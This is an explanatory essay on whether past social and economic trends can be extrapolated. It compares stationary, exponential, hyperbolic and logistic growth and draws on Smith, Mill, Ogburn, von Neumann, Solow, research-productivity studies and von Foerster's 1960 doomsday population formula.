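# Stationary and exponentially growing societies: when past trends can be extrapolated

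## What do "stationary" and "exponentially growing" mean when said of a society?

Forecasts about society mostly rest on the past. A demographer carries a birth rate forward, an insurer counts old claims, and both assume that something will stay the same. It may be the state of society, the rate at which society grows, or the yearly chance of a war or a flood. Forecasters often don't state which of these they assume is constant, and a forecast can fail because of that choice even when the data are good.

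A forecaster might expect the world economy to grow by 2% a year for another century, and also expect wars to break out about as often as they did in the last century, governments to rise and fall in familiar ways, and people to work, marry and retire much as they do now. A long record supports each of these expectations. But 2% annual growth for a century would make the economy about seven times its present size, and it is not obvious that people in a much richer world would fight, vote and work as often as they do now.

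### Two meanings of "stationary"

In statistics, a process is a quantity that varies over time with some element of chance. It is stationary when its statistical properties, such as its mean and variance, do not change over time. Under the strict definition, any run of values (three high years followed by a low one, say) is as likely to begin in 1900 as in 2000. The values themselves can still vary. If someone rolls two dice every morning, the totals range from 2 to 12, but the average stays at 7 and the chance of a double six stays at 1 in 36, so a few years of rolls are a sound guide to the rolls fifty years from now.

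Stationarity is harder to judge in a society than in rolls of dice, because a society has only one history. Statisticians call a stationary process ergodic if a single sufficiently long record reveals its properties, but that record may need to be very long. Suppose a region alternates between calm and violent periods of roughly three centuries each. Its statistics are constant over many thousands of years. Someone with a hundred years of records has probably seen only one kind of period, and will assume its frequencies are permanent.

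Economists use "stationary" in a different sense, to describe a country's wealth. Adam Smith's *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) classed countries as progressive, stationary or declining according to whether their wealth was growing, level or shrinking. His stationary example was China, whose farming, industry and population Marco Polo had described some five hundred years earlier in almost the same terms as the travellers of Smith's own day. North America was progressive. Its population doubled every twenty to twenty-five years, or grew about 3% a year, while Smith put the doubling time in most of Europe at no less than five hundred years, or under 0.15% a year. He argued that wages depend on the increase of wealth, not its amount. England was richer than North America, yet a common labourer earned the equivalent of 24 pence a day in New York and about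 18 in London. Smith thought the stationary state was dull and hard for the poor, because once wealth stops growing, workers have to bid against one another for a fixed amount of employment.

John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), held that all economic growth tends toward a stationary state. He believed the richest countries would reach it very soon if production methods stopped improving and capital stopped flowing abroad. Unlike Smith, he did not dread it. He wrote that a constant population and a constant stock of capital imply "no stationary state of human improvement". Morals, learning and industrial technique could advance as before, but inventions would shorten the working day instead of feeding more people or making more fortunes.

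The American economist Herman Daly (1974) revived the idea in *The Economics of the Steady State* and credited it to Mill. His steady state has a constant population and a constant stock of physical goods, maintained with a low flow of materials and energy. Daly recommended that governments choose this state, whereas Smith and Mill had described a condition that economies would drift into. He stated explicitly that a steady state does not imply static technology. People could get more service out of the same stock, and the stock could move to a new level as technology and morals changed.

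So a society can be stationary in the economists' sense while some measure of it is not stationary in the statisticians' sense, and the reverse is also possible. In Mill's society, capital and population are level while the working day gets shorter decade by decade, so a statistician would find a trend in hours worked. Smith's North America was not stationary in his sense, but if its population really did keep doubling every twenty-five years, its growth rate was constant, and a statistician can treat a constant growth rate as stationary.

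### Aristotle's unchanging world

People once commonly assumed that the human condition did not change. In *Politics*, Aristotle remarked that common meals, the separation of warriors from farmers and much else had been "invented several times over in the course of ages", and he inferred that the same was true of political institutions. He therefore advised using what people had already discovered and mending its defects. In *Metaphysics*, he extended the idea to knowledge in general, writing that each art and science has probably often developed as far as it could and then perished.

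Aristotle also used this idea to argue against Plato's proposals for a city. If such arrangements were good, he said, they would hardly have remained unknown over mankind's long experience, since "almost everything has been found out". He had some evidence for this, having studied 158 constitutions of the states of his day.

In Aristotle's world, arts rise and perish, and presumably wealth does too, but the range of things that can happen never changes. His picture is therefore an early, informal version of a stationary process, not a stationary state. Urbanomic's *Future Trajectories*, an excerpt from the book *X-Risk*, attributes his assumption to the fact that material conditions in the fourth century BC did not visibly change within a lifetime. It adds that if everything possible has already happened, then people have already met every danger, so human extinction, which nobody would survive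 to record, cannot be one of them. Anyone who estimates risks purely from past frequencies makes a milder version of the same mistake.

### An economy that grows at 2% a year

An economy that starts at size 100 and grows by 2% a year has size 100 × 1.02^t after t years, or about 122 after ten years and about 724 after a hundred. It doubles every 35 years. Its size is not stationary, since the average over the second half of the century is far above the average over the first. The yearly gain also rises, from 2 points in the first year to about 14 in the hundredth.

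The constant appears when one takes logarithms. Write Y(t) for the size of the economy in year t. Then

ln Y(t+1) − ln Y(t) = ln 1.02 ≈ 0.0198

in every year, whether the economy stands at 100 or at 700. (The figure falls a little short of 0.02 because it measures growth that compounds continuously and not once a year.) On a chart with a logarithmic scale the economy follows a straight line. A forecaster who extends that line to the year 2126 has therefore not given up the assumption that the future resembles the past. The assumption has only moved one step up, from the level to the growth rate, and a good deal hangs on it there. At 1.5% a year the economy ends the century at 443, and at 3% it ends at 1,922.

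Real growth is uneven, and a constant average rate is compatible with two kinds of unevenness. Suppose that each year brings a random shock with a standard deviation of 2%. If the economy always returns to its old trend line after a shock, statisticians call it trend-stationary, and a slump in 2030 does not affect its size in 2126. If every shock lasts, and growth resumes from the level the slump left behind, the economy follows a random walk with drift. Growth rates are stationary in both cases, but about 95% of outcomes after a hundred years lie between roughly 696 and 754 in the trend-stationary economy, and between roughly 486 and 1,081 in the random walk. A forecaster who is right about the average growth rate can therefore still be badly overconfident about the economy's future size.

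A claim that a society is growing exponentially must also specify which measured quantity is growing. For the economy, the usual choice is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Technology is harder to measure. Daly objected that nobody measures its supposed exponential growth directly, and that people infer it from the growth of production that technology has made possible. This is a good objection to claims about technology as a whole, but a weaker one to claims about a single technology, where engineers can count something definite, such as the number of components on a chip.

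### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

A quantity undergoes **exponential growth** when it increases by a constant percentage per period. In continuous form, Y(t) = Y₀e^(gt), where Y₀ is the starting size and g is the constant growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g, regardless of how large the quantity becomes.

**Hyperbolic growth** has a percentage rate that rises with size. In the simplest case the growth rate is proportional to size, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast:

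dY/dt = aY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(aY₀), where the curve goes to infinity. An economy that starts out growing at 2% a year gets there in 50 years. Its first doubling takes 25 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. A weaker link between size and growth only delays the date. If the growth rate rises with the square root of size, the same economy takes 100 years. No real economy becomes infinite, so the date is best read as the latest time by which the relation between size and growth must have stopped holding.

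The **logistic curve**, or S-curve, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling K:

dY/dt = rY(1 − Y/K), which gives Y(t) = K / (1 + ((K − Y₀)/Y₀)e^(−rt))

The factor (1 − Y/K) slows growth. It is close to 1 while the quantity Y is small and falls to 0 when Y reaches the ceiling K. The yearly gain is greatest at half the ceiling and shrinks after that.

Here are all three for an economy that stands at 100 and is growing at about 2% a year today, with a ceiling of 1,000 for the logistic curve.

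| Years from now | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 125 | 122 |
| 25 | 164 | 200 | 162 |
| 40 | 221 | 500 | 213 |
| 100 | 724 | no value after year 50 | 506 |

After ten years the three economies are within 3 points of one another, a gap that ordinary errors in economic statistics could hide. The hyperbolic economy soon becomes clearly larger than the other two. The logistic one is harder to tell from the exponential one, because even after 40 years it is only 4% smaller, and its ceiling can't be reliably estimated from its past growth. To choose among the curves, a forecaster needs either a much longer record, whose interpretation economists dispute, or a reason from outside the record, such as a physical limit on energy or land.

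### From past frequencies to a forecast

Many questions about the future concern events rather than quantities, and forecasters approach these by counting past cases. A **base rate** is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the **reference class**. If a commuter's train was late on 12 of the last 100 working mornings, the base rate of lateness is 12%. The rate depends on which reference class the forecaster chooses. Suppose it snowed on 5 of those mornings and the train was late on 4 of those 5. On a snowy morning, the commuter could use the 12% rate for all mornings or the 80% rate for snowy ones. The 80% rate fits the day better but is based on only five cases. Forecasters call reasoning from the record of similar cases the outside view. The inside view is reasoning from the details and causes of the case at hand, such as a new driver or frozen points.

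A **structural break** is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, which makes older data misleading. If the railway company lays a second track in March, the commuter's records of a hundred mornings before March are no longer a reliable guide to how often the train will be late. At first, a break is hard to tell from a run of luck. Even if the chance of a late train is still 12%, there is about a 28% chance of ten punctual mornings in a row.

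The **hazard rate** is useful for describing events that could happen at any time. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A light bulb's monthly hazard rate is its chance of failing this month if it still works at the start of the month. The rate may be constant, or it may rise as the filament wears.

With a constant hazard rate h, a forecast for the next T years takes a few lines. Cut the T years into n short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval without the event is about 1 − hT/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times, (1 − hT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter this approaches e^(−hT). The chance that the event happens at least once is therefore

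1 − e^(−hT)

Suppose a type of disaster struck twice in the last hundred years, so the best estimate of h is 0.02 a year. The chance of at least one more is 18% over ten years, 63% over fifty and 86% over a hundred. If the hazard rate changes over time, hT in the formula becomes the sum of the yearly rates.

The arithmetic is exact, but the result is very uncertain because it is based on only two events. The usual 95% interval for a rate estimated from two events in a century runs from about 0.0024 to 0.072 a year, which puts the chance of an event within fifty years anywhere between 11% and 97%. Even that interval is valid only if the rate has been constant.

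Whether a risk is constant depends on the unit used to measure it. If a driver's accident rate per mile stays the same but the miles driven double each year, the expected number of accidents per year doubles too. Similarly, in an economy that grows at 2% a year, if the risk per unit of output is constant, the risk per year doubles every 35 years. If the risk per year is constant instead, the risk per unit of output halves every 35 years.

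### The level, the growth rate and the acceleration

A forecaster who starts from an economy of 100 can assume that its level, its growth rate, or the rate at which its growth accelerates will stay constant. If the level is constant, the economy will still be near 100 in a century, and the past is a direct guide to the future, as Aristotle supposed. If the growth rate is constant at 2%, the economy reaches 724. If growth starts at 2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points every year, it reaches 4% by the end of the century, and the economy grows to about 2,000. If the growth rate starts at 2% and rises in proportion to the economy's size, as on the hyperbolic curve, the curve reaches infinity in year 50 and gives no forecast for year 100.

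Each step up also makes the forecast more sensitive to small errors. A mistake of half a percentage point in the growth rate makes the forecast size of the economy wrong by a factor of about 1.65 after a hundred years. A mistake of only a hundredth of a percentage point per year in the acceleration has the same effect, and few historical series are good enough to estimate the acceleration that precisely.

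The forecaster who expected 2% growth and familiar politics assumed a constant growth rate for output and a constant level for war, government and daily life. These assumptions are mathematically compatible, but they require that the frequency of wars and the pattern of working lives not depend much on how rich and technically capable the world is.

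## Can technology grow exponentially while society stays stable?

A forecaster who expects 2% growth a year along with familiar wars, elections and working lives has to reconcile three claims, each of which looks reasonable by itself:

1. Technological power, meaning what people can make, move and destroy, grows by a constant percentage each year.
2. Social outcomes, such as how often wars break out or how long people work, depend on that power.
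3. The pattern of social outcomes does not change.

Power cannot grow exponentially for long while a social outcome that depends on it stays constant, unless something offsets the growth. Write P for power and X for the outcome, say the number of wars per decade. The three claims are then P(t) = P₀e^(gt), X = f(P), and X constant. If X rises or falls with P, it must change as P keeps growing, though the change may be slow. Suppose each doubling of power makes wars 10% more frequent. At 2% annual growth, a doubling takes 35 years, and no historian could detect a 10% change in so few events. After 350 years and ten doublings, wars would be 2.6 times as frequent. Ignoring a weak link between power and war therefore causes little error in a forecast for the next few decades, but a large error in one for the next few centuries.

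Society can stay stable while technological power grows exponentially if the effect of that power saturates. Once lamps can light a home all night, cheaper light hardly changes when people go to bed. A simple formula for this is X = P/(P + K), where X is the effect as a fraction of its maximum, P is the power, and K is the power at which the effect reaches half its maximum. A tenfold rise in power from K takes the effect from 50% to 91% of the maximum, and the next tenfold rise adds only 8 points. Old records are therefore a poor basis for extrapolation during the first tenfold rise but become reliable again after it.

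Society's control over technology may also grow as fast as technology's power, so that the outcome depends on the ratio of the two. Americans drove about 55 billion miles in 1921 and about 3.2 trillion in 2022. By the federal government's count, road crashes killed about 12 of every 100,000 Americans in 1921 and about 13 in 2022, because deaths per mile fell by nearly 95%. But the rate had reached about 29 per 100,000 in 1937. Better roads, cars and laws took decades to offset the growth in driving.

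Another possibility is that outcomes depend on how fast technological power grows rather than on its level. Adam Smith thought something similar about wages, which he said depend on the growth of wealth rather than the amount. The share of workers who must learn a new trade each decade may also depend on the rate of technological growth. If that rate is constant, such outcomes can be constant too, however advanced the technology becomes. Any of these explanations may hold for one outcome and fail for another, so a forecaster has to argue for it case by case.

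### Korzybski, Ogburn and von Neumann on institutions that fall behind

The Polish engineer Alfred Korzybski argued in *Manhood of Humanity* (1921) that social institutions had never kept up with technology. He compared a geometric series that doubles (2, 4, 8, 16) with an arithmetic series that adds 2 each time (2, 4, 6, 8). Their tenth terms are 1,024 and 20. In his view, science and technology follow the geometric series because every discovery prompts others. Law, ethics, economics and government follow the arithmetic one, or at best a slow geometric one, because tradition, vested interests and a false idea of human nature hold them back. The two groups depend on each other, so the gap strains society until a war or revolution forces institutions to catch up, and then the gap opens again. Korzybski concluded that these "jumps" become more violent and more frequent.

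He was right that even slow geometric growth eventually overtakes linear growth. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year overtakes one that starts at 100 and gains 10 a year after about 135 years. His conclusion about the jumps is less secure, because it depends on how much strain people tolerate, which he did not specify. Suppose war comes whenever technology is a fixed number of units ahead of institutions. Technology adds units ever faster, so wars come more and more often, but each closes a gap of the same size. Suppose instead that war comes whenever technology is twice as advanced as institutions. The gaps then get bigger, but wars settle into a constant rate of roughly one per doubling of technology. The jumps become both more violent and more frequent only if the tolerable gap widens as technology advances, but more slowly than technology itself.

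A long period in which science kept growing exponentially while wars and revolutions became rarer or smaller would count against Korzybski. The Second World War began eighteen years after his book and fits his prediction well. But there has been no war on that scale in the eight decades since, which is evidence against it, though luck or nuclear deterrence may explain this. His claim that law and ethics progress only arithmetically is harder to test, since nobody has a unit for measuring that progress.

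The American sociologist William Ogburn made a related claim in 1922 and tried to measure it. He expected inventions to accumulate exponentially because a larger stock offers more possible combinations (Society for the History of Technology, *William Fielding Ogburn*). Laws, customs and organisations then have to adapt, and he called the delay before they do **cultural lag**.

Ogburn's most detailed example was compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. When most people farmed or worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and a law that made injured workers prove their employer's negligence worked tolerably well. Factories and railways caused many more accidents. Ogburn applied the fatal accident rate of 1913 to the industrial workforce of 1870 and estimated about 3,500 deaths that year. He judged that the country needed compensation laws by sometime between 1850 and 1870.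 No state had one in force before 1910, and nearly all the heavily industrial states had one by the end of 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century.

A society can have a lag of this kind without becoming less and less stable. Suppose institutions always suit the technology of fifty years earlier, and technology grows by 2% a year. Technology is then about 2.7 times as advanced as the technology the institutions suit, in both 1900 and 2000. The mismatch worsens only if growth speeds up or the lag lengthens. Ogburn thought material change was speeding up, and he feared that lags would accumulate until society removed many of them at once in a revolution. It would weaken his view if later lags proved shorter in proportion to the faster pace of invention, or if laws or beliefs changed first and technology followed in a large number of cases. He accepted that such cases exist but thought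 they were the minority in modern times.

The weak point of Ogburn's method is choosing the date when a lag begins. It is easy to find out when a law passed, but deciding when a country first needed it requires a judgement about what the law ought to be. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the concept of cultural lag as subjective, yet many intellectuals kept using it. The psychologist Floyd Allport, in his 1924 review *Social Change: An Analysis of Professor Ogburn's Culture Theory*, praised the treatment of lag but objected that Ogburn treated culture as something separate from human action. The accident laws partly support his objection. Germany and Austria passed theirs in the 1880s, a generation before the American states, so machines alone cannot explain the American delay. Employers saved money under the old rules, and a lag that persists because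 someone profits from it may end quickly when political power shifts.

In *Can we survive technology?*, John von Neumann (1955) gave a physical reason to expect this stability to end. He argued that because human reaction times and habits barely change, faster transport and communication mainly let governments, firms and armies operate over larger areas in the same time, rather than do the same things in less time. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, this expansion gave societies room to absorb the tensions that new technology created. The expansion must end once operations cover the whole Earth, which he thought they nearly did by the 1950s. He noted that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to be viable military units.

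In terms of the three claims, territory had grown along with power and had limited power's effects. The argument also shows how a forecaster might foresee a structural break that past data don't show. Two centuries of successful expansion would look like a reliable pattern until there was no more territory to expand into.

Von Neumann did not think governments could solve the problem by banning dangerous technologies, because useful and harmful techniques are too close together. He hoped instead for a long run of small, correct decisions. His mechanism would be in doubt if states could absorb faster technology without new territory, for example through treaties or deterrence. He declined to predict whether there would be a war, but he expected the crisis to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. By then there had been serious nuclear scares but no third world war, which leaves the matter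 open.

Von Neumann's forecasts of particular technologies had mixed success. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world, but he also expected people to be controlling the climate within a few decades. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of his essay with comments, points out that scientists still cannot predict the effects of climate interventions in enough detail, and that fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than people feared in the 1950s. Von Neumann himself warned that most first guesses about how technology will transform politics are wrong.

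He ended hopefully, observing that humanity had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble". This forecast from a base rate fits poorly with the rest of his essay. If earlier generations came through because they had room to expand, their success is weak evidence that people will come through again on a planet with no room left.

### Balanced growth and durable institutions

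Economists have a precise model of a society in which technology compounds while proportions stay fixed. On a **balanced growth path**, output, capital and wages all grow at constant rates, and the ratios that describe the structure of the economy do not change. Robert Solow's growth model of 1956 has such a path. In a common version, output is

Y = K^a (AL)^(1−a)

where K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers, A is the level of technology, and a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Let technology grow at rate g and the workforce at rate n, and suppose that people save a share s of output while a share d of the capital wears out each year. Capital then settles at a fixed multiple of yearly output:

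K/Y = s / (n + g + d)

If capital exceeds this multiple, replacing worn-out machines uses up so much of the saving that capital grows more slowly than output until the ratio is restored. With saving of 24%, workforce growth of 1%, technology growth of 2% and wear of 5%, capital is worth three years of output. A century later, wages are about seven times as high, but capital is still worth three years of output, the return on it is unchanged, and workers receive the same share of income. This is a worked example of the escape through the growth rate, because the ratio K/Y depends on g, the growth rate of technology, and not on the level A.

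The model shows that exponential growth and a stable social structure are compatible, and there is also evidence for this. In 1961, the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed a steady capital-output ratio, return on capital and income shares among the broad facts of growth in rich countries. Later data fit less well, as labour's share of income has fallen in many countries since about 1980. Timo Boppart and Per Krusell, in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2020), found that working hours have fallen by a little under half a percent a year, which roughly halved them over 150 years. A forecaster could still extend this regular trend, which resembles the shortening working day that Mill hoped for, but someone who expected hours to stay at their 1870 level would have been wrong by a factor of two.

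Some political and cultural institutions have survived enormous economic change. In *The Uses of the University*, the American university president Clark Kerr counted about 85 institutions in the Western world that date from 1520 or earlier and survive in recognisable form. About seventy are universities, and the others include the Catholic Church and the parliaments of Britain, Iceland and the Isle of Man. Income per person in Britain has risen roughly twentyfold since 1520.

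But Kerr counted only the survivors. Henry VIII's government closed some 800 religious houses in England and Wales between 1536 and 1540, and many of them had looked just as permanent. Institutions that survive can also change greatly. Parliament in 1520 met when the king summoned it and represented a small propertied minority, while today's Parliament chooses the government and answers to nearly every adult. A forecaster in 1520 who predicted that Parliament would still exist in five hundred years would have been right, but would have learned little from that about who would govern. The growth model doesn't help here either, because it contains no wars, elections or revolutions. It supports stable economic ratios, but extending that stability to politics requires a separate argument.

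### What keeps the growth rate steady

So far this section has taken the growth rate of technology as given, as Solow's model does. If people have to work harder and harder to keep that rate constant, the first of the three claims is in doubt.

Economists describe the link between research and technology with an **idea production function**. In its simplest form, the growth rate of technology equals the number of researchers times research productivity, which is the percentage growth that each researcher contributes. Paul Romer's influential 1990 model treated research productivity as constant, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, yet the economy's productivity grew no faster at the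 end of that period than at the start.

Jones proposed a different function:

g_A = αSA^(−β)

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. With β = 0 this is Romer's case. With β above 0, each percentage gain makes the next one harder, and g_A stays constant only if S grows fast enough to offset the fall in A^(−β). That requires researchers to grow β times as fast as technology, so in the long run

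g_A = (growth rate of researchers) / β

If β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing, technology keeps improving, but ever more slowly, and after a century it grows by only 0.25% a year. Economists call this theory **semi-endogenous growth** because the model explains how people produce ideas but takes as given the growth of the population that supplies the researchers, which determines the long-run growth rate.

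Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether research productivity has fallen. They divided spending on research and development by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, and compared this measure of research effort with the growth that the research produced. For the United States as a whole, they used growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour cannot explain. From the 1930s to the early twenty-first century, research effort rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Total factor productivity growth therefore fell by nearly half despite the additional research. If research productivity keeps falling at that rate, a country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

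Computer chips are the clearest case. The number of components on a chip of a given size doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the end of the period studied, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A logarithmic chart of density alone would show an almost perfectly straight line, with no sign of the growing research effort that sustained it. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for deaths averted from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85% of the firms in a broad American sample. Bloom and colleagues conclude that exponential growth has come from large increases in research effort that offset falling productivity.

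Research effort cannot increase this way forever. If researchers make up 1% of the workforce and their number grows by 4.3% a year while the workforce grows by 1%, everyone would be a researcher in about 140 years, so the increase has to slow down well before then.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions these measurements, asking why each researcher should be expected to add a constant percentage to technology. Research productivity could also be measured by the absolute amount each researcher adds. The choice matters much more for chips than for the whole economy. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number of components that each researcher added per chip rose more than a hundred-thousand-fold, and by that standard ideas became far easier to find. In the whole economy, total factor productivity only roughly tripled over the period, so the absolute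 gain per researcher still fell by a factor of more than ten. Percentage gains are the right measure for a forecaster who wants to extend a constant percentage growth rate.

Studies of single products found that research productivity fell within chips and within crops, so the decline can't be explained only by a richer economy spreading its research over more kinds of products. New fields have not made up for these losses, because research productivity has also fallen far across the whole economy. This matters because progress may be expected to get harder in established products while the easy gains move to new fields.

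The data are also imperfect. Official figures for research spending leave out much informal tinkering, and those for output miss some improvements in quality. Such errors could change the figure of 41 considerably but could hardly turn the fall into a rise. Research effort has grown 23-fold, so if research productivity had stayed constant, productivity would have grown 23 times as fast as in the 1930s. Statisticians could not plausibly have missed that much growth. A more serious uncertainty is why research productivity fell. The loss is permanent if researchers have used up the easy discoveries, but if they increasingly duplicate one another's work, some of the decline will stop once their number stops growing.

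How much research productivity falls for each gain in technology also varies between fields. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, but density grew by about 35% a year (continuously compounded). Research productivity therefore fell by only about 0.2% for each 1% gain in density. The corresponding figure for the whole economy is about 3%, so a forecaster cannot apply a single value of β from the national figures to every technology.

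U.S. output per person grew by about 2% a year after 1950, so steadily that the rate looked permanent. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), John Fernald and Charles Jones attributed about 0.4 points of this growth to rising education and 1.2 points to a rising share of workers in research. Both increases have to end, since people can't spend their whole lives at school and not everyone can do research. About 0.4 points came from population growth, the one source that could in principle continue indefinitely. If the other sources ended and the population kept growing at its old rate, output per person would double every 173 years instead of every 35.

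The exact split depends on the two economists' estimate of how strongly the number of researchers affects the output of ideas. They did not predict an immediate slowdown. China and India could supply many more researchers for decades, and the economists also mentioned, more speculatively, that machines might take over some of the work. Still, a growth rate can pass every statistical test for stationarity while its causes are running out.

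Even the contribution of population growth is uncertain. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and women in most rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. Jones examined the consequences in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Suppose that the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate η along with the population, and that technology is growing at rate g₀ when the decline begins. In the same idea production function, technology then approaches a ceiling:

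A_max / A₀ = (1 + βg₀/η)^(1/β)

If technology initially grows by 1% a year, the population shrinks by 0.5% a year and β = 3, technology never doubles. Even if ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), technology would level off at e^(g₀/η), or about 7.4 times its starting level, because only a finite number of researchers would ever live and they could discover only a finite amount.

Living standards in this model level off, as in Mill's stationary state, but the population keeps shrinking toward zero. Jones found that policies to raise the birth rate may fail to prevent this if governments adopt them too late. The forecast depends on fertility staying below replacement for centuries, a bold extrapolation from a few decades of data. A country could also put a larger share of a smaller population into research, but that share can't keep rising forever.

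## Has human growth been steady or accelerating over the long run?

American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, as David Roodman noted in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). A constant rate is a less safe assumption than those two centuries suggest, because the world economy probably grew by less than 0.1% a year for most of the last 12,000 years, so growth sped up at some point. If growth speeds up whenever the economy gets bigger, a forecaster should expect it to do so again, but if it sped up once or twice for particular reasons, the long record is a much weaker guide to the next century.

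### Henry Adams and the power of coal

The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure the speed-up in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904). He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of the rise came from better engines, which by 1900 got three or four times as much power from each ton, so the tonnage must have doubled only about every fourteen years. He checked his estimate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

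Doubling every ten years is exponential growth. Adams's law showed acceleration because he assumed that power had doubled more slowly in earlier centuries, perhaps every 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth. He admitted that he had no figures for this and that "theory may assume what it likes". He scorned the two generations who had grown old expecting Mill's stationary state, and he predicted that any American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. At his rate, power would have grown 1,024-fold between 1900 and 2000. World energy use rose roughly tenfold, and better machines cannot explain the hundredfold difference.

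Adams also calculated a date for the end of the process, though not from coal. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that each lasts the square root of the previous one's length in years. The mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so an electric phase would last about 17 years and an "ethereal" phase about 4, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the limit would come in about 2025.

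The square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Adams counted in years, but the same rule would have given 1978 if he had counted in decades and 1905 if he had counted in months. The rule therefore predicts nothing, although Adams did say that physicists rather than historians would have to supply the real formula.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, had much better data. In 1960 they published a formula in the journal *Science* that they had fitted to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

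N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula differed from the estimates by about 7% on average. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator goes to zero and the calculated population goes to infinity. The three called this doomsday. The date is Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday, and they put the statistical uncertainty at five and a half years either way.

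The article was partly a joke, but it made a serious argument. In most species, crowding makes animals compete for food, which slows growth, and the population follows a logistic curve. People can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might cope with nature better and grow faster. According to the article's calculations, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence available in his day, and Napoleon to within 30.

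| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| July 2026 | about 475 | 8.3 |

The last UN figure comes from a statement by Egypt's statistics agency in Sada El-Balad's *Statistics Agency Announces Egypt's Population Has Reached 108.6 Million* (2026). The US Census Bureau's own estimate for the same month was 8.2 billion, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026).

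For more than thirty years, world population was higher than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still slightly ahead in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. Yet the relation behind the formula had failed by then. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining until doomsday, which is 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and has fallen ever since, dropping below the required rate in about the mid-1970s. By then population had built up such a lead that the formula took another twenty years to catch up, so anyone comparing only the totals would have noticed the structural break two decades late.

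The trend broke because birth rates fell. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1950s, about 2.5 in the late 2010s and 2.23 by 2026, when the population was growing by only 0.83% a year. The three authors had written that only deliberate control of fertility could prevent doomsday, and imagined a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population at a chosen level. Some governments did try to limit births, China's most forcefully, but fertility also fell steeply in countries that never set a target, as people became richer, moved to cities and kept their daughters in school.

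### Why the curve reaches infinity

The population formula belongs to a family of curves on which the growth rate rises with some power of size. Write y for the size of the population or economy, and a and b for constants:

dy/dt = ay^(1+b)

The growth rate is ay^b, so b = 0 gives exponential growth and b = 1 the simplest hyperbolic growth. To solve the equation, divide both sides by y^(1+b) and integrate from today, when y = y₀:

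y₀^(−b) − y^(−b) = abt

y(t) = (y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

If b is above 0, the expression in brackets shrinks by the same amount, ab, every year. It must therefore reach zero, and at that moment y is infinite. The time this takes is

T = 1/(aby₀^b) = 1/(bg₀)

where g₀ = ay₀^b is today's growth rate. At 2% growth this gives the familiar 50 years for b = 1 and 100 years for b = 0.5, but 500 years for b = 0.1.

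Each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^b, so the next doubling takes 1/2^b as long, or about 71% as long when b = 0.5. Infinitely many doublings that shorten at this rate add up to a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1, so y would grow without limit in a finite time. When b = 0, every doubling takes equally long, and infinitely many would take forever.

The curve reaches infinity if b is above zero, and the size of b affects only when. Von Foerster's formula corresponds to a b of about 1.01. Later estimates vary widely, but most of the debate is about whether historical evidence supports any value above zero.

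### More people, more ideas

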